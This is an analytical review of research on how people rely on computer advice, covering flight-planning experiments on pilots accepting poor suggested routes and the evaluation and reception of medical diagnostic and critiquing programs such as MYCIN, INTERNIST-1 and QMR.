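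Layton and colleagues traced the difference in the pilots' choices to one navigation point, where a pilot could either turn towards Chicago or carry on past the storm. Pilots who sketched their own routes had to choose the next leg there, so they looked closely at that part of the map and saw how near the shorter leg came to the forecast storm. This led several of them to consider that the forecast might be wrong, and one wondered aloud what would happen "if the system moved further north". Pilots with a suggested route had the same weather data, but the task didn't require them to examine that leg. They usually looked at the whole route on the national map, checked the fuel and time, and accepted it.

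None of these routes was a bad choice, though two of the sketchers left the original route too late, which wasted fuel. Layton and colleagues had expected suggestions to make pilots think less about uncertain forecasts, but had not realised that this would affect Case 1. They admitted that, as designers, they had overlooked the same thing as the pilots who used the automatic version.

In Case 2, the computer's suggestion made up for wind data that some pilots had not looked at. The storm on a flight from Oakland to Joliet looked smaller at its southern end, so going south seemed easier, but the headwinds there were strong. Four sketchers went south, which took about 3 percent more fuel and eight more minutes. Three of the sketchers had never opened the wind map. Of the ten pilots with the request version, seven hadn't opened it either, but nine went north, as the computer suggested.

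### A poor route between two storms

Case 3 was a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio through scattered thunderstorms. Some reached 43,000 feet, and the aircraft could climb only to 33,000. When the limits allowed no turbulence or rain, the computer suggested an eastern route between two severe storms. Summer storms in Texas are volatile, and these two could have merged. The program could not represent this danger because it treated the forecast as certain. Layton and colleagues chose the case for this reason, using real weather records. If a pilot changed the limits to allow light turbulence and light rain, the program found a better route to the west.

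One sketcher, three pilots with the request version and four with the automatic version chose the eastern route. An undated NASA report on the experiment, *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, by Smith, McCoy and colleagues, says in its summary that one of the designs "caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor flight amendment". The ratio is right, but it compares four pilots with the automatic version with one sketcher. Suppose five of the 20 pilots in those two groups would have chosen the eastern route whichever version they used. If the 20 were divided at random into two groups of ten, at least four of the five would land in the same group about 30 percent of the time (an exact test gives p ≈ 0.30). Case 3 alone is therefore weak evidence that the automatic version led pilots into danger.

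Case 1 shows clearly that a suggestion changes which route pilots choose, but all the routes in that case were acceptable. Case 3 involved a real danger, but the numbers are too small to show that the suggestion caused the bad choices. They are also too small to show whether an automatic suggestion is worse than one the pilot asks for, since the results differed by only one pilot.

Avoiding the eastern route did not guarantee a good plan either. One sketcher's route went around the eastern edge of the weather and used 24 percent more fuel than the western route. Another sketcher made six attempts before settling on a route. Layton and colleagues rejected the idea that making people do more of the work is enough to prevent bad decisions, and called its extreme form a "straw man".

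In Case 4, a single storm near Dallas lay on the way from Albuquerque to New Orleans. The computer suggested going north, which saved three minutes and about 2 percent of the fuel. But the storm was drifting northeast, and pilots normally pass upwind of a storm, which here meant going south. Seventeen pilots went north, ten went south and three kept to the original route, with no clear difference between the versions. Layton and colleagues concluded that pilots differ in how they weigh a small saving against a small risk, and that nobody can say objectively who is right. The formula for joint accuracy can't be applied to such a choice, because it only works when every answer is right or wrong.

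### Whether "overreliance" explains the choices

Layton and colleagues thought "overreliance" was too shallow an explanation for why four pilots accepted the eastern route from the automatic version. The four did fit the usual description of overreliance, which is accepting machine advice that one's own knowledge or the available data should lead one to reject. But pilots who simply trusted the computer would have had no reason to look for another route, and nine of the ten with the automatic version explored both sides of the weather.

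One participant compared the computer's suggested eastern route with the original, then sketched a western route and checked it for turbulence. The forecast showed moderate turbulence over the last third of the flight, so he rejected the western route and took the computer's. Several others also ruled out the western route because of one fault, without comparing the two routes as a whole, which left only the eastern route. They did not seem to consider that the storms on either side of it might move.

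A sketcher reached the same route without any suggestion. He chose one leg at a time and turned east early on to avoid a storm forecast to the west. Each later choice followed from that one, and he never went back to compare the two sides. After the session, both he and the pilot with the automatic version said that the western route was better. They knew enough to reject the eastern route but didn't use that knowledge when choosing.

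This is good evidence that the pilots weren't blindly obedient, but it is weaker than "nine out of ten" makes it sound. A pilot with the automatic version already had one route on his screen, so he probably had to produce only one more to count as having explored both sides, while a pilot with the sketching version had to draw two. Trust may also have affected how critically the pilots examined each route. A pilot who rejects his own route because of moderate turbulence, then accepts the computer's route between two severe storms, may be judging the computer's route more leniently than his own.

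The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If pilots trust the computer too much, an airline might warn them about its errors or train them to be more sceptical. If the display keeps them from looking at the dangerous part of a route, the designer has to change it. Layton and colleagues suggested having the computer show the best route on each side of a storm, so that pilots would have to look at the weather to choose between them. They also suggested a warning when a route came too close to a developing storm. They tested neither idea, and they cautioned that pilots might consider only the routes on the screen and miss a better one.

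More recent research mostly uses "over-reliance" for the behaviour and treats its cause as a separate question. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and gives a belief in the system's superiority as one possible cause. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the same behaviour can come from user error or a wish to avoid responsibility. One of Layton's pilots praised the flight planner by saying that using it was "like delegating responsibility". This usage seems sensible because it lets researchers count how often people accept bad advice without assuming they all do so for the same reason.

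### People who hardly studied the advice

In another experiment, many people do seem to have accepted wrong advice without much thought. Dijkstra (1999), in *User agreement with incorrect expert system advice*, compared the 36 people who always agreed with an expert system's incorrect advice to the 35 who disagreed at least once. Those who always agreed reported less mental effort, remembered less when questioned, and thought the cases were easier.

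Dijkstra explained this with the Elaboration Likelihood Model, a theory of persuasion from social psychology. According to the theory, people sometimes weigh the arguments in a message and sometimes rely on a simpler cue, such as its source. Dijkstra concluded that the people who always agreed had hardly studied the advice and just trusted the system.

Half the participants caught none of the errors, so *r* in the formula for joint accuracy was zero for them. It is less certain that low effort was the cause, because the participants' own answers determined which group they were in. People who knew little about the subject might have agreed with everything, remembered little and found the cases easy because they could not see what was wrong. An experimenter could test whether effort was the cause by making some people study the advice more carefully and counting the errors they caught.

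Some experimental evidence suggests that people trust a computer's advice before they know how accurate it is. *Persuasiveness of expert systems* (1998) reports an experiment with 84 people, who considered expert systems more objective and rational than human advisers even when both gave the same arguments. They also thought a problem was easier when the advice supposedly came from an expert system and appeared as rules. These opinions do not show how often people would act on a wrong answer, but they do suggest that if-then rules, which builders offered so that users could check the reasoning, may also make the advice look more authoritative.

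Dijkstra's participants and Layton's pilots may therefore have accepted bad advice for different reasons. Asking Dijkstra's participants to study the advice more carefully might have helped them. The pilot who sketched a western route and checked it for turbulence was already making an effort, and needed a better way to compare the two routes.

### Knowing when to ignore the program

Lehner, Mullin and Cohen analyzed the problem mathematically in a 1989 paper, *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* Their analysis works like the formula for joint accuracy.

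In one hypothetical example, a program is right 70 percent of the time and a user working alone is right 60 percent of the time. The user accepts half of the program's advice but can't tell good advice from bad. When she rejects it, she has less time left and solves only 40 percent of those problems. Together they are right in 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 55 percent of cases, which is worse than either alone. If she accepts 70 percent of the good advice and 30 percent of the bad, the figure rises to about 66 percent, which is still below the 70 percent she would get by accepting all of it.

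They then changed the order of events, so that the user first decides whether she can solve the problem herself and consults the program only if she thinks she can't. Suppose she predicts her own success correctly 70 percent of the time. Working alone, she would solve 60 percent of the problems. She recognises 70 percent of these and solves them herself, which gives 42 percent right. She needlessly takes the other 18 percent to the program, which gets 70 percent of them right and adds 12.6 percentage points. She would have got the remaining 40 percent of the problems wrong, but she takes 70 percent of these to the program, which adds another 19.6 points. The total is about 74 percent, better than either the user or the program alone.

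The user in this last example only has to judge her own ability, not the program's advice. The automatic flight planner makes this strategy harder to use because it displays an answer before the pilot has decided whether he needs one. However, the calculation assumes that the user takes no time to decide whether she needs help, and that the program does equally well on the problems she finds easy and those she finds hard. A brittle program may fail on the unusual cases where she most wants help.

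Lehner and colleagues also argued that, without strong evidence, designers should assume users can't tell good advice from bad. To do so, they reasoned, a user less accurate than the program would have to outperform it before doing any work on the problem. This assumption is too pessimistic when the user has information that the program lacks. The technician who sees boxes in front of the air intake can reject the advice to fit a new cut-out without being better than the program at diagnosing pumps in general.

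One way to help users judge advice is to teach them how the program works. *User-Interaction with Self-Learning Systems* (Tolcott, Lehner and Mullin, 1989) describes a 1987 experiment in which Lehner and Zirk tested this. The person and the expert system each had only part of the data, so they had to cooperate. The experimenters taught some participants nothing about how the system reasoned and gave others a short explanation of inference networks, which link pieces of evidence to conclusions, with a diagram and a simple example. They also varied whether the person and the system solved problems in the same way.

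People who had received the explanation performed better whether or not their method matched the system's. They performed best when the two methods differed. This supports Woods's preference for diverse designs over redundant ones, but only when the user understands the other method. The most useful thing for a pilot to know about the flight planner might be that it treats forecasts as certain, because he would then know to check any route that passes close to a storm.

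The participants in the 1987 experiment had learned a simple task in a brief training session, so the result might not apply to experts with their own habits. Tolcott and colleagues ran a related experiment with eight Air Force specialists who select targets for air strikes. The specialists had to explain why a simulated program had ranked some enemy air bases above others, and half of them had a one-page summary of the program's steps. Those with the summary identified 111 of 172 factors correctly, compared with 96 of 172 for the others. With four people in each group and large differences between individuals, the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance.

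The program also gave a high value to attacking unsheltered aircraft at a base even when there were only one or two of them, which Tolcott and colleagues considered contrary to any reasonable answer. They noticed this flaw only after scoring the specialists' responses. If the experimenters could miss such a flaw, a one-page summary will not always be enough for a user to find it.

### Showing the suggestion later

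Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, added 27 dispatchers, the airline staff who plan flights from the ground, to an analysis of 30 pilots. They concluded that a suggestion shown early, while the person is still working out what the problem is, significantly affects how people assess the situation as well as how they compare solutions, and that a poor suggestion can strongly influence them to make a poor decision. Airlines and other users of such programs commonly rely on a human to catch the program's mistakes, but that person is a less reliable check than they seem if the program has already influenced how they see the problem.

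The obvious remedy is to have people work on the problem before they see the computer's answer. Hayes, Larson and Ravinder tested this in *Weasel* with 18 members of the US Army and Air Force. Their program, also called Weasel, listed the ways an enemy might arrange its forces. In one of three scenarios, the list left out every arrangement in which the enemy defended all the approaches. The participants sometimes saw Weasel's list first and sometimes made their own first. Two experienced judges scored the results.

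Across the three scenarios, Weasel improved the participants' lists. The less experienced participants gained most, and the experts did not improve significantly. The incomplete list did not lower the average score, but some participants repeated its omission. The paper gives their number as three in one place and five in another, compared with one person who made the same omission without Weasel's help. Three of the five were experts. Four had made their own lists before seeing Weasel's, so working on the problem first had not kept them from repeating the omission.

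This is weaker evidence against the remedy than it appears. Participants rotated through three procedures, and in two of them they made their own list first. If the order made no difference, about three or four of the five mistakes would still have come from those two procedures. With so few mistakes, the experiment could have missed a real benefit.

Hayes and colleagues suggested that brittleness is more dangerous when the computer gives a single risky answer than when it gives an incomplete list. A pilot who accepts a dangerous route has nothing to fall back on, while a planner who copies an incomplete list still has several useful possibilities and can add more. Another possible remedy is for the computer to withhold its own answer and comment on the user's. Other researchers tested this with laboratory staff identifying antibodies in blood.

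### One bad suggestion per pilot

The flight-planning experiment could separate the effect of advice from that of experience, which Roth and colleagues could not do when they watched technicians at work. The experimenters randomly assigned each pilot a version of the program, and every pilot faced the same storms. When nine pilots in one group choose a route and two in another group do, the program almost certainly caused the difference.

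Layton and colleagues picked Case 3 because the program's suggestion was poor, so the 40 percent acceptance rate applies to one difficult problem and doesn't show how often such a program would mislead pilots on ordinary flights. Every pilot also worked through the cases in the same order. Those with the automatic version explored less than the sketchers in the first two cases and more in the last two. The weather may have caused this change, or the pilots may have become more confident with the tools.

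The participants also had very little time to learn how the program behaved. After a few months, a dispatcher might notice that its routes tend to pass too close to storms and check for this, or might see hundreds of good routes and stop checking. An experiment with four problems over three hours is too short to show which would happen.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a later experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from about 80 percent to 20 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82 percent to about 46 percent among very experienced ones. This is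 much firmer evidence that wrong advice can mislead skilled people than the earlier result of four pilots out of ten. But every reader saw the correct suggestions first, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the effect came from the system's good record.

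## Medical diagnostic programs in trials and in practice

The builders of the first medical expert systems wanted to know how often their programs gave wrong advice, so they tested each program alone on cases that doctors had already written up. Later researchers had doctors and students use the programs, and found smaller benefits than the early tests might have suggested.

### MYCIN and the meningitis specialists

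*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) tested how well MYCIN chose drugs for meningitis, an infection around the brain, before the laboratory had identified the cause. A physician who did not know the program's rules picked ten varied and difficult cases from a county hospital's records. Five Stanford specialists, a trainee specialist, a resident and a medical student prescribed treatment from a written summary of each case. The researchers also ran MYCIN on the summaries and included the treatment each patient had actually received, for a total of ten prescriptions per case.

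Eight specialists from other institutions then judged all 100 prescriptions, without knowing who had written them or that one prescriber was a program. They found 65 percent of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, compared with an average of 55.5 percent for the Stanford specialists and 30 percent for the student. MYCIN's drugs covered the organism responsible in every case, while the student missed a treatable organism three times.

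The judges did not know the prescribers' identities, so they could not favour or penalise the computer. MYCIN received 52 favourable ratings and the best Stanford specialist received 50, so a different choice of cases could easily have reversed the order. But the test is good evidence that MYCIN could prescribe about as well as specialists for cases like these.

It also shows how hard it can be to judge whether advice is right. For one patient, MYCIN prescribed penicillin. Four judges would have done the same, but the other four wanted to add a second drug until the laboratory had identified the organism, and they marked MYCIN's choice as unacceptable. MYCIN's accuracy (*p* in the formula for joint accuracy) therefore depends on which specialist judges it.

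MYCIN was also given a finished summary, after doctors had examined the patient, ordered tests and decided what to write down. The test therefore can't show whether a busy doctor would enter equally good information, or make a better decision after reading the advice. Yu and colleagues left the program's acceptability to doctors and its effect on patients for later studies.

### How INTERNIST-1 ranked diseases

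INTERNIST-1 was a more ambitious program, intended to diagnose diseases across all of internal medicine. Jack Myers, a physician famous for solving difficult cases, and Harry Pople, a computer scientist, began the project at the University of Pittsburgh in the early 1970s. Randolph Miller joined them as a medical student. *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) describes a knowledge base with over 500 diseases and about 3,550 findings, such as symptoms, test results and facts from the patient's history.

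The program did not chain rules together as MYCIN did. Each disease had a list of findings, and each finding on the list had two numbers. Its evoking strength, from 0 to 5, represented how strongly the finding suggested the disease. Its frequency, from 1 to 5, represented how often patients with the disease had the finding. A finding also had an import, from 1 to 5, for how much it needed explaining in any patient. The program turned these values into points:

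| Value | Finding present and explained (evoking strength) | Expected finding absent (frequency) | Finding present but unexplained (import) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | n/a | n/a |
| 1 | +4 | −1 | −2 |
| 2 | +10 | −4 | −6 |
| 3 | +20 | −7 | −10 |
| 4 | +40 | −15 | −20 |
| 5 | +80 | −30 | −40 |

Suppose a patient has a history of alcoholism, a tender liver, jaundice and a fever. On the program's list for alcoholic hepatitis, these findings have evoking strengths of 2, 2, 1 and 0, which give 10 + 10 + 4 + 1, or 25 points. The patient hasn't vomited, though most people with the disease do (frequency 4), so the score falls by 15. He also has a swollen knee, which hepatitis does not explain. If this finding has an import of 2, the score falls by another 6 points, to 4.

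The program scored every disease that could explain at least one finding, then identified which diseases competed with the highest-scoring one. Two diseases competed if together they explained no more than one of them did alone. A second liver disease that explained only the jaundice would compete with hepatitis. Gout would not, because it explains the knee problem, which hepatitis does not, and the patient could have both diseases.

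The program accepted the highest-scoring disease as a diagnosis if it was at least 90 points ahead of its nearest competitor. Otherwise, it displayed questions chosen to confirm the leading disease, eliminate some competitors or distinguish between the last few, depending on how close the scores were. After accepting a disease, it set aside the findings that disease explained and repeated the process with the remaining findings. It could not withdraw a diagnosis that later evidence contradicted.

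In the sample session that Miller and colleagues published, the user entered 50 findings that were present and 15 that were absent, all in the program's vocabulary, before the first question appeared. Miller (2010), in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR)*, estimates that a session typically took 60 to 90 minutes, including the time to translate the case into that vocabulary.

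Even then, the doctor could not enter everything they knew into the program. In Miller's example, a patient with appendicitis has pain that starts around the navel and moves to the lower right abdomen within hours, followed by fever. A patient with Crohn's disease, a long-term inflammation of the gut, has had fever and pain in the lower right abdomen for a long time, and later gets pain around the navel. The program could record whether the pain was acute or chronic, but not the order in which the symptoms appeared, so the descriptions of the two patients would be almost the same.

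Miller and colleagues tested INTERNIST-1 on 19 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published in 1969. The patients had 43 major diagnoses in total. The program found 25, the hospital's own doctors had found 28, and the experts whom the hospital invited to discuss the cases had found 35. The program also named 11 diseases that the patients did not have, while each group of doctors named 13.

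These results are impressive for such a simple scoring method, but Miller and colleagues had started with 42 cases and dropped 23 because the knowledge base lacked at least one of the major diagnoses. They reasoned that a program can't be expected to find a disease it doesn't contain. That is fair for testing the scoring, but it removes the cases on which a brittle program is certain to fail, and a doctor with a new patient can't rule out such a case in advance. Miller and colleagues concluded that the program was not reliable enough for clinical use.

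### From the "Greek Oracle" to a set of tools

In *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*, Miller and Masarie (1990) gave the consultation model its medical name, the "Greek Oracle" model. Fred Masarie, a doctor, had joined the Pittsburgh project in the 1980s. He and Miller described how their views had changed while working on INTERNIST-1, and argued that the early developers' ambitious model of diagnostic help was partly responsible for doctors' limited acceptance of the programs.

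Edward Shortliffe, who had created MYCIN, agreed with them. He restated the argument in *Knowledge-Based Systems in Medicine*, writing that a doctor who consulted an oracle answered its questions and otherwise deferred to it. He said this made poor use of doctors' special skill in observing patients and gave them too little control over how to apply the program's knowledge to a particular case. Miller later added that few doctors lose all their diagnostic abilities when a case is difficult, so they rarely need a program to take over the whole case.

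Woods had made much the same criticism in 1985 by reasoning about a hypothetical machine. Miller and Masarie had spent years building a real one, and people don't often blame their own design for a disappointing result. But they were also developing its successor, which gave them some reason to think the design needed to change.

The successor, Quick Medical Reference (QMR), ran on a personal computer. It kept INTERNIST-1's knowledge base but divided the program into smaller tools, and the doctor chose which to use. Miller describes three levels:

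- The simplest tools worked like an electronic textbook. A doctor could look up the most common findings of a disease, or find out which diseases resemble gout, within seconds.
- The intermediate tools combined several pieces of information. If the doctor entered fever, a heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and a low red-cell count, QMR listed 135 possibilities, with a bacterial infection of the heart at the top.
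- The most elaborate tools analysed a whole case, as INTERNIST-1 had done.

Another tool started from a diagnosis that the doctor suggested. It listed the findings that the diagnosis explained, the findings it predicted but the patient lacked, and those worth checking next. A doctor who suspected lupus could use QMR to check it directly and stop when she had learned enough. With INTERNIST-1, she would have had to enter the whole case and answer whatever questions followed, which might have concerned a different disease.

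This change gave the doctor control, but she still had to read through 135 possibilities and decide which were worth pursuing. Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits (1987), in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, had observed that lists generated from the INTERNIST knowledge base were usually too long to narrow the diagnosis much, but could serve as a checklist of things the doctor might have overlooked. An irrelevant item on a checklist wastes a little time, which is less serious than a wrong diagnosis from a program that may lead to the wrong treatment.

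The developers had practical reasons for the change, too. Pople wanted to build a program that could reason about time, anatomy and the severity of a disease. Myers had already spent about ten years on the knowledge base, and said he did not have another "person-century" left to build the one Pople's program required. QMR kept the old knowledge base and left the doctor to judge what it couldn't represent.

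Giving doctors more control also meant that they had more to learn, because they had to know which tool suited a problem instead of only answering the program's questions. The Pittsburgh group gave free copies of an early version of QMR to doctors who took a tutorial lasting three half-days. Miller recalls that they expected functions the program did not have and did not think of some that it had. Even highly capable doctors could not use it productively after a one-hour lecture and demonstration. They had to work on problems that mattered to them, with an experienced user beside them.

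Masarie left the university in 1990 to form a company that sold QMR, and another firm later bought it. Miller suspects that sales eventually faltered because the training was inadequate. He gives no figures to support this, but it fits what the group had seen at its tutorials.

### Doctors and students with the programs

By the 1990s, several diagnostic programs were on the market. Berner, Webster and colleagues compared four of them, including QMR, in *Performance of Four Computer-Based Diagnostic Systems* (1994). Ten expert clinicians wrote 105 difficult case summaries based on real patients, and the researchers entered each case using the vocabulary that each program's developer supplied.

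Depending on the program, the list included the correct diagnosis in 52 to 71 percent of cases. Only 19 to 37 percent of the diagnoses on an average list were relevant, so a doctor would have to discard roughly two to four suggestions for each relevant one. The programs left out more than half of the diagnoses the experts thought reasonable. But each program added about two diagnoses per case that the experts had not thought of but considered relevant.

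Those two extra diagnoses are the best argument for using such a program, since even experts could learn from it. Berner and colleagues concluded that the programs suited physicians who could use the relevant suggestions and ignore the rest, but they did not test whether ordinary doctors could do so. A test of this type measures only the quality of the list, so researchers would still need to observe doctors using it.

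Friedman, Elstein and Wolf (1999), in *Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation*, tested two diagnostic programs, QMR and ILIAD, with 216 participants at three American medical centres that had not helped to develop them. A third of the participants were faculty physicians, a third senior residents and a third final-year medical students. After some training, each worked through nine difficult written cases. For each case, they listed possible diagnoses without help, then consulted one of the programs and made a new list.

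The correct diagnosis was on 39.5 percent of the lists before the consultation and 45.4 percent afterwards. This was a net gain, as participants added the correct diagnosis in 232 consultations but dropped it in 117.

One participant's data were lost, which left 1,935 consultations. Participants had the correct diagnosis on their first list in 764 of these and dropped it in 117, or 15 percent. They added it in 232 of the other 1,171, or 20 percent. If the same rates applied to easier cases, doctors would on average drop more correct diagnoses than they added whenever their chance of listing the correct diagnosis unaided was above about 56 percent. The rates probably wouldn't stay the same, because doctors are less likely to abandon a diagnosis they feel sure about. Still, the calculation suggests that a program that helps with hard cases could be useless or harmful if doctors consulted it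 about every patient.

Students gained more than residents and faculty, and QMR users gained more than ILIAD users. The two programs covered different diseases and calculated their rankings differently, so QMR's flexible tools may not explain the second result.

The design's main weakness was the lack of a control group. Everyone worked on a case alone first and then again with a program, so some of the changes may have come from thinking about the case a second time. A comparison group could have reconsidered the same cases with a textbook, or with nothing. Unlike the earlier tests, the trial shows how doctors' lists changed when they consulted a program, but not exactly how much the program contributed. The participants also didn't have to treat anyone, so the results can't show whether patients would have been better off.

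### Computers and paper forms for abdominal pain

The best-known trials involving patients tested a different type of program. Sudden abdominal pain can come from appendicitis, which needs surgery, or from something harmless, and junior doctors often have to decide on the cause quickly. Starting in the 1970s, F. T. de Dombal and his colleagues developed a program to help them. It used Bayes' formula to calculate the probability of each disease, starting from how common the disease is and adjusting for each new finding. It was therefore closer to the statistical rules that Meehl had defended than to MYCIN.

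*Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) compared doctors' diagnoses and decisions before and after eight centres installed a small computer to aid diagnosis. The study covered more than 250 doctors treating 16,737 real patients, with a similar mix of cases in both periods. But a before-and-after comparison measures the combined effect of everything that changed when the computer arrived, including how doctors collected information.

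To use the computer, a doctor had to record the patient's symptoms in a standard way. A tired junior doctor examining a patient at three in the morning might forget to ask where the pain began. A printed form with a space for the answer would remind him, and he might then recognise appendicitis even without looking at the computer's probabilities.

In *Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, Sutton (1989) reviewed the field and criticised the studies for poor design, bias and selective reporting. He wrote that the computer was less accurate than clinicians, but accepted that patients' treatment and outcomes had improved where hospitals introduced it. He attributed much of the improvement to structured data collection and some to the feedback doctors received on their performance, and recommended that future work concentrate on these instead of the computer.

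Sutton's *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?* compared the accuracy of two versions of the program with that of doctors in 6,962 cases at three Scottish hospitals. The original version was right in 48 to 59 percent of cases, an amended version in 56 to 62 percent, and the doctors in 65 percent. Better answers from the computer are therefore unlikely to explain the whole improvement, though a less accurate program can still help if it catches mistakes that the doctor would miss.

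If Sutton was right, the benefit came largely from having doctors gather data for the machine, a job that Woods thought designers should not leave to the user. Doing this seems to have improved the doctors' own decisions. The difference from the consultation model may be that the doctors were collecting facts they needed anyway and could use themselves.

To separate the computer's effect from the form's, researchers need one group with both, one with the form alone and one with neither. *Systematic review of the effects of care provided with and without diagnostic clinical prediction rules* reports comparisons of this type, including how often a patient's appendix had burst, which can happen if surgery comes too late. The rate with the diagnostic aid was 0.47 times the rate under ordinary care, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.19 to 1.15, so the true effect could have been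 anything from a large reduction to a small increase. The rate with the aid was 0.81 times the rate with the form alone, with an interval from 0.31 to 2.16. The review also rated the appendicitis studies at high or unclear risk of bias, because doctors and assessors knew which patients were in which group. These results can't confirm Sutton's explanation, but they give no firm evidence that the computer added anything to the form.

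### Why so few doctors used the programs

Miller and Masarie blamed the oracle design for part of the programs' poor reception. A survey reported in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* (1981) gives this some support. Teach and Shortliffe asked 146 physicians to rate the importance of various abilities in a consultation program, from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). The physicians gave the highest average rating, 1.42, to a program's ability to explain its decisions. Never making an incorrect diagnosis averaged −0.45, and becoming the standard for acceptable practice averaged −0.80. Teach and Shortliffe concluded that physicians would reject a program that gave dogmatic advice, however accurate it was.

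However, 85 of the 146 respondents had signed up for a course on medical computing, and the other 61 came from a questionnaire sent to Stanford physicians, of whom 41 percent replied. The survey also asked respondents what they wanted at a time when most of them could not yet have used such a program. MYCIN could explain its advice, but it never went into routine use.

A simpler explanation is that few doctors can spend 60 to 90 minutes at a terminal for one patient. Until QMR, they also needed an account on a research computer at Stanford. The physicians in the survey thought inefficient use of their time was the least likely of the 17 possible effects they considered, perhaps because they imagined a much faster program.

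Much of the delay came from the lack of electronic patient records. Szolovits and Pauker, in *Categorical and Probabilistic Reasoning in Medicine Revisited*, called the absence of accessible clinical data "perhaps the greatest limitation" on medical decision support. Doctors had to type in each patient's details by hand, usually in a different format and vocabulary for each program. This would have been an obstacle for any design, but the oracle design made it worse because a program meant to solve the whole case needed the whole case entered. A doctor using QMR to look up the complications of diabetes had to type only one word. The length of a session was therefore partly a result of the oracle design, not a fully separate explanation.

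Evidence about legal worries is mixed. The physicians Teach and Shortliffe surveyed thought serious legal and ethical problems somewhat unlikely, but expected patients to blame the program for errors in treatment. *Why doctors don't use computers* reported that practising physicians were more concerned than students and residents about how computers might affect their professional role. It also found that physicians' attitudes affected how much they used a hospital information system, and suggested this as a major reason clinical computers had spread slowly. Evidence about actual use is stronger than a survey of intentions, but a system that stores and retrieves patient information creates different legal risks from one that suggests a diagnosis.

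Schwartz and colleagues noted that physicians were actively consulting few programs, if any, in 1987, and blamed the programs' unreliability. Rule-based systems had succeeded in jobs such as finding faults in telephone lines, but people can tolerate a missed fault more easily than a wrong diagnosis in a seriously ill patient. Programs like INTERNIST-1 could not follow how a disease develops, or recognise when another disease or an earlier treatment had changed its symptoms. Unreliability is a convincing reason for doctors not to trust a program for all of internal medicine, but a less convincing reason not to trust MYCIN, which prescribed as well as the specialists in its test.

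Doctors may also not have needed much help. In Sutton's Scottish hospitals, they were more accurate than the computer. Doctors did need help with the difficult cases in Friedman and colleagues' trial, where they initially listed the correct diagnosis less than half the time. But a doctor who rarely sees such cases may forget how to use the program, and if she feels sure of a wrong diagnosis, she has no reason to open it.

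QMR comes closest to testing these explanations. It replaced the oracle with tools the doctor controlled, answered many questions within seconds and ran on an office computer, yet its sales eventually faltered. The abdominal-pain system did not catch on widely either. Clyma and Lancaster (1993), in *Computer aided diagnosis of abdominal pain*, report that seven English health districts tried it in 1987 and only two still used it routinely after 12 months. Removing the oracle design was evidently not enough to make a program popular.

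QMR may have been more popular than INTERNIST-1 would have been on the same computer, but comparing the two programs can't show this because the hardware, speed and marketing changed along with the design. A better test would put the same knowledge base on the same computers in two sets of hospital wards, with the oracle design in one set and the tools in the other, and count how often doctors used each after a year. On the available evidence, the oracle design probably discouraged doctors mainly by making sessions long, and the lack of electronic records would have limited any program that needed a lot of patient information.

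Schwartz and colleagues also argued that examining a physician's plan is far easier for a program than creating one. Some developers had already built programs to examine such plans, including ATTENDING and ONCOCIN.

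## Critiquing programs built for medicine and design

A critiquing system, or critic, takes the user's plan as input and comments on it. *Engineering expert critics for cooperative systems* (Silverman and Wenig, 1993) gives the example of a spelling checker, which can't write a memo but can find mistakes in one that someone else wrote. In the 1980s researchers built critics for anaesthesia, cancer treatment, circuit design and kitchen design, where mistakes are much harder to define than misspelt words.

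A critic needs the user's proposed solution as well as the description of the problem that an ordinary expert system needs. Irandoust (2006), in *Critiquing systems for decision support*, treats this extra input as the distinguishing feature of critics. With a critic, the user no longer has to accept or reject a solution that she had no part in producing.

### From the user's plan to a comment

In *Critics*, Fischer, Lemke and colleagues (1991) broke critiquing into steps, which the pump example can illustrate. The technician wants to reset the thermal cut-out and run the pump at half speed until morning. The consultation program had no way to accept this plan, but a critiquing program would start from it.

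The user first gives the program the symptoms and her plan, then picks the plan's goal, "keep cooling water flowing overnight", from a list. A program could instead infer the goal from the plan. That would save her a step, but it would risk the kind of mistake Suchman recorded at the photocopier, where the help system treated a closed cover as a sign that the users had finished.

Next, the program analyses the plan, and two of its rules match. One is that a motor with its cooling fan on the same shaft gets less air at low speed. The other flags any cut-out more than five years old.

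The program then has to choose what to comment on. A good critic doesn't mention the age of the cut-out, because that is no reason to change a plan that only has to last until morning. Silverman and Wenig describe a component that finds the differences between the user's solution and the program's own, and decides whether each is worth bothering the user about. Builders may find it easier to add checks than to decide which results to leave out. A technician reading eight remarks about a temporary repair may miss the one about the fan.

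Last, the program explains that half speed will slow the fan, that the motor has already overheated at full speed, and that a standby pump would avoid the problem. She may have another solution, such as a portable fan in the workshop. If the program lets her add the fan to her plan, it can repeat the analysis; otherwise, she can ignore the comment and carry on. She still has her own plan, whereas in the consultation model, rejecting the program's answer left her to start the problem again.

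Designers also have to choose when comments appear. Silverman and Wenig call a critic passive if it runs only when the user asks, and active if it starts by itself. A critic may comment while the user is still working or wait until the plan is finished.

### Differential and analytic critiquing

A critiquing program can evaluate a user's solution in two ways. In differential critiquing, it works out its own solution and compares it with the user's. In analytic critiquing, it checks the user's solution for features known to cause trouble, and doesn't need a solution of its own. Hagglund (1993) drew this distinction in *Introducing expert critiquing systems* and thought the better choice depended on the application.

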